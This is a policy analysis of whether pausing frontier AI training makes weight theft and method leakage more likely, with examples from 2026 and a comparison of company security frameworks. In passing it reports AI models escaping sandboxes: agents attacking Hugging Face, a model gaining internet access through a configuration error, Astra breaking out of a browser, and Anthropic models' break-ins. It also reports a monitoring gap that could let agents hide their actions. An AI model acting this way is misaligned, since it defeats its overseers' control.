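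In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American company's model, but the company stays ahead because it has more chips. In one ending, the US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to give that company more computing power while the company rebuilds its models more safely. The scenario illustrates how a country with many chips might keep its lead during a slowdown after a theft, but the writers chose that outcome, so it is not evidence that the plan would work.

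The objection is much weaker in a full pause, because the leader is not using its extra chips to improve its models. Those chips would help only after the pause, when the leader could use them to catch up. The AI Futures Project relies on this, arguing that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That would work only if the United States noticed the theft in time and the thief had not already used its lead to do something irreversible.

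A strict slowdown can also use up most of the advantage in chips. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving their models. A company with 16 times its rival's computing power would then have 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 times the rival's total for capability research. If the rival spent half of its own computing power on that research, the leader would have only 1.6 times as much as the rival. The published safety research might also improve capabilities, and the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that this would be worth another 5% of the company's computing power. That would double the ratio to 3.2, a fifth of the original advantage.

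China's chip shortage may not last either. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, through legal sales, smuggling and, above all, rented time in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly back with it. A thief could use the same data centres to run or improve a stolen model. The rental rules the United States tightened in 2026 would make this harder, and so protect a pause as well as the ordinary American lead.

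Some uses of a stolen model need far fewer chips than building its successor. A state that wanted the model for hacking could do serious damage with a modest number of copies, even if it never overtook the leader in research. The leader might also end its pause as soon as it discovered the theft, because officials who believe every month counts are unlikely to wait to see how well the thief can use the model.

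## Whether a pausing developer attracts theft

A theft does more damage during a pause because the stolen model stays current for longer. A separate claim is that pausing also makes theft more likely, so that a developer with a given model would face a higher monthly theft rate if it paused than if it kept training.

Developers tend to pause just after they have built something alarming, so if attempts at theft increase during a pause, the cause might be the model rather than the pause. Isolating the effect of pausing therefore requires holding the model constant. A model that can break into well-defended computers would interest spies whether or not its developer stopped training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April, months before the summer's training pauses, that its model Mythos was capable enough to be a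 target for well-resourced attackers.

The theft rate has two parts:

theft rate = serious attempts per month × chance that an attempt succeeds

A pause might increase the number of theft attempts, but a developer that uses the time to improve its security makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Pausing then increases the expected number of successful thefts only if attempts grow by a larger factor than the chance of success falls.

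### Why rivals and spies might try harder

Announcing a pause can reveal that a developer has a powerful model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI counts a model's cyber capabilities as "critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. A foreign intelligence service could have learned from the post that OpenAI had a model worth stealing and that some of the work on it did not meet OpenAI's own security standard.

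OpenAI would soon have revealed much of this anyway. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the critical rating and described how Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber capabilities. The August announcement therefore gave attackers about four weeks' notice. A pause that kept a model unreleased for a year would give them much more. The announcement would be least useful to the most capable intelligence services, which may already know what the leading companies are building.

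A developer can avoid the signal by pausing quietly. Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April and described the freeze in its post of 31 August. But secrecy would defeat the purpose of a pause meant to persuade other developers to slow down too.

A pause might also give attackers time to study the developer's systems. An intruder has to find out where the weights are, which accounts can reach them and how the company watches for large transfers. Some of this knowledge goes out of date when a fast-growing company builds new systems, so it would last longer if a pause stopped the building. But a developer can also change its existing systems, as OpenAI did in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services, cut standing privileges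 (access that an account holds all the time) and isolated risky work from the internet. Those changes would have made an intruder's earlier knowledge less useful. Rapid growth can also help attackers. Anthropic found in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was adding infrastructure so quickly.

A pause could make theft more attractive to some attackers and less attractive to others. Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model, so if the leader pauses before a release, theft may be the only quick way to get its newest one. This would matter most to a state or criminal group that has no frontier developer of its own and cannot build a comparable model. A rival that can train strong models could instead catch up while the leader waits. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could do this in about a year, and a Chinese developer that expected to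 succeed might not want to risk a theft that would end the American pause if discovered.

### Why insiders might leak

Some employees might leak because they oppose the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving the usual reason for opposing one: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An employee who agreed with him might reveal what the model can do to build pressure for its release, but would have little reason to leak the weights, since China could then use them. An employee who believed everyone should have access to powerful models might well leak the weights, because a pause achieves little once anyone can download the model.

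Other employees might leak because they think the public or outside experts should know about a danger. OpenAI suspected something like this in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company began investigating after an article described Astra's design, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. It suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who proposed Plan C, and dismissed them on 1 October.

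The three fired researchers deny breaking any rules. They told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' version of the story, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

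Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case is weak evidence that pauses cause leaks. The researchers thought AI development was moving too fast. Wang had signed the July letter and written publicly about the danger of "speeding towards" AI that improves itself. A pause would have met part of their complaint, so it might make employees like them less inclined to leak. It could make them more inclined to leak if a company paused because of a serious danger and hid the reason.

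Employees who object to a company's speed can also speak openly, which embarrasses the company without giving away its methods. Axios reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him.

Disputes over leaks also happen when nobody is pausing. OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later that year published the best-known argument for much stricter security at AI labs. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

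### What a pause can do for defence

During a pause, fewer people and programs need to use the most capable models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Each suspended job meant one fewer program that an attacker, or the model itself, could have used to reach the rest of the network.

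The company can also move engineers to security work and use the time to rebuild systems that were too busy to take offline. Anthropic began its largest effort of this kind in April, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

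Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy several terabytes of weights to an outside computer. It did not publish how many accounts had access before or after the reduction, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder theft became.

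Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered this transfer together with the summer's pauses, but Fortune (2026) also dates its start to April, months before Anthropic paused any training environments in response to the July incidents. The company gave up product development and some research time for this work, but did not need a general halt to training. A pause should therefore get credit only for security improvements that the developer could not have made while it kept training.

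The timing of the security work also matters, because announcing a pause can attract attackers at once, while improving security takes months. In an invented example, attackers normally make two serious attempts a month, each with a 5% chance of success, for an expected 0.10 thefts a month. When the developer announces a pause, attempts double to four a month. After three months, the developer finishes its security work, and each attempt's chance of success falls to 2%.

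| Period | Attempts per month | Chance that each succeeds | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| First three months | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| After the security work | 4 | 2% | 0.08 |

The chance of a theft during the first three months is 45%, compared with 26% if the developer had kept training with its old security. The lower rate afterwards does not make up the difference until month 18. In reality, security would improve gradually, so the developer would make up the difference sooner. If it finished the security work before announcing the pause, it would begin the pause at a rate of 0.08 and avoid the higher risk of the first months.

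### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, mainly to stop their own models from breaking into other systems. Some of the measures they took, such as blocking internet connections and limiting what each account can reach, also help against thieves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described how OpenAI used its second pause, which began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

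| Pause | What stopped | How long | What became public | Theft or leak reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, the largest planned training run of this kind, and Astra work below the new security standard | Two weeks for the models intended for release; until 28 August for the largest run, according to OpenAI | Astra's possible, and later confirmed, critical cyber capabilities | No theft reported |
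| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Less than two weeks, ending on 1 October | The model's escape attempt, and flaws that OpenAI's agents found while testing its defences | An alleged hidden recorder, and an investigation into a suspected leak of model designs |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, and some cyber tests | Several weeks; Anthropic still had some environments paused on 31 August | Three break-ins by its models, and the weak protections around its tests | No theft reported |

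The alleged recorder is the closest case to an attempted theft during a pause. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found it on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company believed someone had installed it two days earlier, when training was paused. Executives used the room for confidential discussions of research and product plans, as Compton and Casiano reported in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations.

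The timing does not show that the pause prompted the alleged attempt. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the court documents, places Alfozan's alleged enquiries about meeting rooms between 17 August and 16 September, before the September pause began. They started ten days after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, which would fit the idea that news of a powerful model attracts spies. But Alfozan already worked at OpenAI and could have had many other reasons.

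No court has found him guilty, and prosecutors have not settled on a motive. In a filing quoted in Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), they suggested that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers later said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete, and on 24 November a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

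The case offers some evidence about defence. A specialist team found the device while searching the room for surveillance equipment, about two days after it was allegedly installed. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But the search protected conversations rather than weights, and OpenAI has not said whether it searched more often because of the pause.

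Outsiders have also confirmed little of the improvement in OpenAI's computer security. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The escape attempt in September came after the August security work, which had therefore either missed at least one serious configuration error or failed to prevent a new one.

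These pauses were too short to show whether pausing attracts theft. At a monthly theft rate of 0.10, the chance of a theft within two weeks is about 5%. If a pause doubled the rate, the chance would be about 9%. In either case a developer would most likely see no theft in two weeks, so the lack of a reported theft is almost no evidence about which rate is correct. The pauses were also partial, and both companies changed their security at the same time, which makes the effect of pausing even harder to isolate. A better test would need longer pauses and figures on attempted intrusions before, during and after them. Neither company has published such figures.

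### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

As of late November 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that a rival company or foreign state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND described are the closest cases, but neither was a confirmed theft by a competing state.

In her Senate testimony of April 2026, Toner called copying the weights of a leading model "non-trivial but possible", but her examples of successful theft all involved other material: an attacker took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages in 2023, a Google employee took files about AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. None of these thefts happened during a publicly announced training pause, so a pause is clearly not necessary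 to attract thieves.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who copied a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest break-in by the company's own models, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. That break-in happened in another organisation's test environment, which Anthropic watched less closely than its own systems, so the company might notice the theft of its weights sooner.

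Developers may also know about a theft long before the public does. The New York Times reported the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only in July 2024. With a similar delay, a theft during the pauses of August and September 2026 might not become public until well into 2027.

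## Know-how and staff that leave during a slowdown

A developer's methods can leak without a break-in. A researcher who resigns keeps what she has learned, and the company that hires her benefits from it. A slowdown could make such departures more common.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A developer can guard its weights by limiting how much data leaves its machines. Such limits would not stop algorithmic secrets from leaking, because according to Toner these are often only a few sentences long, perhaps just one.

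The developer may never find out that a former employee has taken an idea elsewhere, and it could not undo the loss if it did. A court can order the employee to delete files but cannot make them forget the idea. The idea would become less valuable only if newer methods were developed, which would not happen during a full pause.

A departing employee can easily describe an architecture or an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, but nobody can memorise thousands of training environments or trillions of words of data. Engineers who adapt software to a particular kind of chip remember a good deal of that work, but much of what they know is useless to a company with different chips. Toner made a similar point about chip designs, which are of little use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory.

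| What leaves | Can one person remember it? | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture or optimiser | Yes | Chips, data and a training run |
| Training recipe (the order and settings of the training steps) | The main steps, but perhaps not every setting | Chips, data, a training run and experiments to fill the gaps |
| Datasets and training environments | No | A copy of the files, or the money to build or buy its own |
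| Engineering for particular chips | Partly | Similar chips and a team of engineers |
| Model weights | No | Chips to run the model |

A rival that hires one of the leader's researchers therefore learns what to build but still has to build it. If that takes four months, a leaked idea can give the rival a better model before a six-month pause ends only if it leaks in the first two months. Stolen weights would still be dangerous in the fourth month, because the thief could use them much sooner.

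### How a slowdown changes each route

During a slowdown, a developer produces fewer new secrets that could leak, but the people who know the existing ones may have more reason to leave and take that knowledge with them.

A slowdown could make it easier for rivals to hire a company's researchers. A researcher who joined to build the strongest model may not want to spend a year waiting, and a rival that is still racing can offer her more computing power for her experiments. If a company kept only 5% of its computing power for improving its models, as the AI Futures Project suggests, many of its capability researchers would have little to do. Employees who think AI development is moving too fast would be more likely to stay, but if they mostly work on safety, they may not know the methods a rival most wants.

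A full pause limits what a rival can learn by hiring. Someone who leaves six months into the pause knows no more about new methods than someone who left on the first day. In a race, the same person would bring the rival six months of further discoveries.

The pauses of 2026 don't really test whether people would leave during a longer slowdown. OpenAI's mostly lasted about two weeks, no longer than a common notice period, and few researchers would change jobs over a pause that short.

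A slowdown probably makes start-ups more attractive to researchers too. If its rules apply only to the largest developers, a researcher can escape them by founding a small company. A start-up has few chips, so it is unlikely to overtake the leader soon. But it may have the leader's methods with weaker security, and its investors or partners may be in countries that are not slowing down.

Methods also spread through conversation, without anyone changing jobs. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, and that people talked too freely at parties in San Francisco. A slowdown would give staff less news to pass on, but it could also give them more occasions to talk, since companies that slow down together would want their safety researchers to compare results.

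Companies already publish much less than they did. Aschenbrenner recalled that they had published nearly everything until a couple of years before he wrote, but that the leading ones had since stopped publishing their advances. A slowdown would leave companies with fewer new methods to publish, but governments might demand more disclosure to check that they were complying. Toner argued that useful disclosure need not give much away, because it overlaps little with the details of how to build a model. She wanted companies to share the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient, and their progress towards automating AI research.

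Papers on safety methods are harder to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A paper on how to stop models cheating at their training tasks could also help a rival get better results from its own training. A slowdown gives rivals more of this know-how because it moves people and computing power into safety research, and more still if companies have to publish the results. Companies could show sensitive papers only to other companies that are slowing down, but then fewer outside researchers could check them.

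### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI know-how is Linwei Ding's. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company in China. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

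In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence of this but let the other seven stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The US government later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

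In this case, an employee of a company with strong security copied confidential files for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his badge while he was in China so that he seemed to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Yet the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). A trained spy in the same job might have taken more.

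The case is weaker evidence of what stolen know-how is worth. Ding took no model weights, and he argued that he never managed to disclose the secrets to anyone, according to Courthouse News. Much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for itself, so a Chinese company could not have used it directly. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. If that was true, his memory may have been worth as much as the files, but he made the claim while trying to raise money.

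Ding copied the files for his own business while Google was competing at full speed. A slowdown at Google would not obviously have made him more or less likely to copy them.

### Disputes over departing staff

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), the company alleged that Li copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day that about $7 million from his xAI shares became available. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

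xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that Li had revealed its methods in a presentation during his job interviews. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, the methods that had given the best results and the problems it had found in training. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim without allowing xAI to amend it again. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that asking candidates about earlier work is a routine part of hiring. She found nothing to suggest that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. She added that a company does not misappropriate a secret merely by receiving it passively.

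The judge decided only whether xAI's claims against OpenAI would be legally sufficient if true, not whether Li took or revealed anything. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it has no xAI secrets, according to Konduparty (2026).

The case does show how little a developer can do once a method has left the company. If xAI had been able to continue its case, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it heard. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, predicts that proving use will be one of the hardest questions in such disputes. Outsiders can rarely tell how a developer trained a model by testing the finished product.

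Researchers also tend to leave in groups. In an earlier ruling, Lin noted that eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Eight researchers from different teams could together reconstruct much of a training recipe, even though each might know only a single method well.

Apple and OpenAI have accused each other of similar conduct, though over consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, when more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI advised recruits not to quit immediately, so they would keep access to confidential data during their notice period, according to The Decoder's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly running a "coordinated campaign"*. OpenAI denied stealing secrets and filed its own claims in November. It said an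 employee had spent six months at OpenAI, learned its hardware plans and gone back to Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple had already said it found no evidence for OpenAI's accusations, according to The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple*.

None of these people left because their employer had slowed down. Staff already move between competitors in large numbers, and a slowdown would add to those moves.

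### Ways to keep methods inside

The most direct remedy is to let fewer people know each method. Aschenbrenner estimated in Situational Awareness that only dozens of people at a company need the important details of a breakthrough, although more need the general idea. He wanted companies to vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He thought this could work because some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

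Suppose that n people know a method and each has a chance p of joining a rival in any given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them joins a rival within t months is:

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

The table gives this chance over a year for illustrative values of p.

| People who know the method | p = 0.25% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 45% | 70% |

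If a slowdown doubles departures from 0.5% to 1% a month, a company can more than offset this by cutting the number of people who know a method from 40 to 10. The real chance of a leak could be lower, because people who join a rival don't always reveal what they know, or higher, because methods also leak through conversation.

Compartments slow research, since people cannot build on results they have not heard about. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would still be better off doing secret research at 90% of full speed than doing faster research that China could steal immediately. A company that wants to slow down might not mind delays to its capability research, but compartments also delay safety research, which is the purpose of the slowdown. Safety researchers often need to test the newest model in many ways and to know how their colleagues trained it. Compartments can also keep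 employees from learning about a danger, and Toner warned companies not to use protecting secrets as an excuse for withholding information about risks.

Vetting is slow too. A standard US government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). After Edward Snowden leaked files from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour. Those measures protect files better than what staff remember, which they can pass on in conversation without anyone's approval. State employment law may also discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely, a barrier that Toner asked Congress to consider removing.

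The origins of AI researchers make vetting harder. AI Frontiers cited a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came from China, and warned that the government might be unable to complete checks on many of them. MacroPolo based the count on a 2022 conference and judged origin by where people took their first degree, so the figure is old and approximate. The count also included researchers working in China, so the share at American companies was probably lower.

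Toner wanted companies to identify which people should not have access to sensitive secrets, rather than adopt measures against immigrants in general. A company that excluded all its Chinese researchers would lose their work and might drive some of them, along with what they knew, to the rivals it feared.

Higher pay might persuade some people to stay, particularly if the company pays it only at the end of the slowdown. But The San Francisco Standard reported in 2025 that rivals were offering some researchers nine-figure sums over several years. Shares would also give staff less reason to stay if investors expected the slowdown to reduce the company's value. Money may not persuade researchers who want to leave to train stronger models.

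Legal limits on changing jobs are weak in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The state refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. According to Mondaq, it also does not recognise "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine that lets courts stop people from taking jobs in which they could hardly avoid using their old employer's secrets.

A company could still pay departing researchers to wait before starting elsewhere. During a pause, they would have to wait until it ended because their knowledge would stay current, whereas in a race much of it might be out of date after six months. Companies that slow down together might instead agree not to hire one another's staff, but this would raise antitrust problems. Toner reported that company lawyers already advise limits on sharing information about distillation because they fear antitrust liability.

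Criminal penalties come only after a secret has leaked, and Ding's prison term was short. Aschenbrenner thought government help would be necessary partly because governments can threaten leakers with prison. He also expected adequate security to require "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which would make the work less attractive to the people a developer most needs.

The strictest remedy is an isolated site like Los Alamos, where the scientists who built the first atomic bomb lived under guard with little outside contact. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, replied that even SL5 would confine only small groups to sealed facilities, because most employees do not need to read a frontier model's weights.

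Nevo's answer works better for weights than for methods. An engineer can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, but a researcher who designs a training method has to know that method wherever she works. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect methods as well as weights, and would have put all research staff in sealed facilities. A company that did this at the start of a slowdown would be asking its most sought-after employees to accept both confinement and less ambitious work. It would probably lose fewer of them if it isolated only the teams that know its newest methods, and did so before the slowdown began.

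## How much security a pause needs and what developers have promised

Vetting staff, isolating teams and protecting model weights all cost money and slow research, so a developer planning a pause has to decide how much security is enough. The answer depends on how long the pause will last, who wants to steal the model and what they could do with it before the pause ends.

### Security for short, long and open-ended pauses

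Assuming a constant theft rate, as in the earlier calculation, gives a rough idea of how the requirement grows. If a developer will accept a chance q of losing its model during a pause of T months, the highest monthly theft rate it can tolerate is:

h = −ln(1 − q) / T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table sets q at 10%.

| Length of pause | Highest tolerable monthly theft rate | Chance of theft within a year at that rate |
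|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.105 | 72% |
| 12 months | 0.0088 | 10% |
| Five years | 0.0018 | 2% |

A developer whose model would probably be stolen within a year could still pause for a month at fairly low risk. Nobody can measure a real theft rate this precisely, but longer pauses clearly need much better security, even before considering who the attackers are.

SL3 is probably enough for a pause of a few weeks if the leader's rivals are commercial. An American company that ran a competitor's stolen weights would risk prosecution, and it would struggle to keep the secret because so many of its staff would know. The more likely thieves are criminals who want to sell the model and employees who want to take something to their next job, and SL3 is meant to stop both. A short pause also adds little to the damage from a theft. If the thief improves the model at half the leader's normal speed,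 a one-month pause gives it only two weeks' worth of progress at the leader's normal pace.

A year-long pause needs at least SL4 security if a rival state is trying to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to match an American model that had stopped improving, so a developer that protected its model from theft could pause for most of that year. If China stole the model in the first month, it would have 11 months to build on the copy.

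Whether SL4 would be enough depends on how much the state wants the model. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the research group Palisade Research, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that SL4 might protect a company that was number 400 on China's list of targets. A company pausing with a model that could automate AI research would be much higher on the list. IFP expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing such a model because they could use it to train their own. A year-long pause with that model therefore calls for SL5, while SL4 might be enough for a weaker one.

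Security alone cannot preserve the lead in an open-ended halt. After about a year, China would have matched the halted model through its own work, so guarding the old weights would no longer keep it behind. The halt can last only if the serious rivals stop too. The developer would then need SL5 against any capable state that had not stopped, and would have to keep improving its defences as attackers improved their methods. Protecting the weights might become easier if the developer had no further use for its newest model and could store them offline, whereas researchers doing safety work need to run the model.

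### How company frameworks link capability to security

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. Each company describes dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and states what protection a model with each capability requires. If that protection is not in place, the company is supposed to stop work on the model or withhold it from release.

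The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers models that can do AI research, because the theft of these models would threaten a pause the most.

| Company | Threshold | Security | Attackers left out | If competitors do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can replace all its researchers and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | About SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Leading states at full effort, and anyone bound by a credible safety regime | Makes no promise to meet the recommendation alone |
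| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | SL3 | Most state attackers | May accept security that matches other companies' similar models |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate any Google team that improves AI | SL4 | Leading states at full effort | Same exception |
| OpenAI | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's own High standard | Not stated | May lower its safeguards but must stay more protective than the competitor |
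| OpenAI | "Critical": AI research is fully automated | Development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Not stated | Same exception |

Models meet Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for doubling the rate of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not cover AI that merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Such a model could still be very valuable to a thief whose own research was slower.

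At this threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require about SL4, although RAND did not design SL4 to withstand a leading state's best effort. The policy excludes attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime from this requirement, since members of the regime need not treat one another as threats. By that reasoning, a pause would need less security if China joined it under a credible agreement.

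Anthropic's plan for itself is less specific. The company promises "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and reported in April that these projects had begun. It also promises to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. For models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, it promises to keep at least its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3.

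In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, which leaves a gap that matters for a pause. It reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many people bypassing a public model's safeguards than from one of the few employees able to steal the model. For models that speed up AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI. Neither argument covers the risk that a rival steals a model to overtake a developer that has paused.

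Google DeepMind justifies its recommended security levels by weighing the harm from theft against the harm security does to innovation. For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only SL2+, its name for SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It accepts that states might want these models but expects automated defences to limit the damage. It recommends SL3 once AI has accelerated research, arguing that much of the acceleration would come from the company's wider systems, which a thief who took only the weights would not have. Once AI research is fully automated, a thief with enough computing power could soon build something far stronger, so the company recommends SL4 despite the harm to innovation.

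Google DeepMind also says the whole field must adopt SL4. But it lets itself continue development with weaker security in some cases, for example if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If another company trained an equally capable model with poor security, Google DeepMind could cite that company's practice to justify its own. Google DeepMind also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures RAND listed, so outsiders have less to check.

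OpenAI has the clearest stopping rule. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which could mean about four weeks. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level.

OpenAI had to apply the same rule to Astra in cybersecurity. It suspended some work on the model in August, when it first thought the Critical level was possible, and was soon preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Less than four weeks after first raising the possibility, OpenAI confirmed the rating and described the safeguards that rating required. Nobody could build SL5 in that time, so OpenAI's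 standard for a Critical model must demand much less. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late November.

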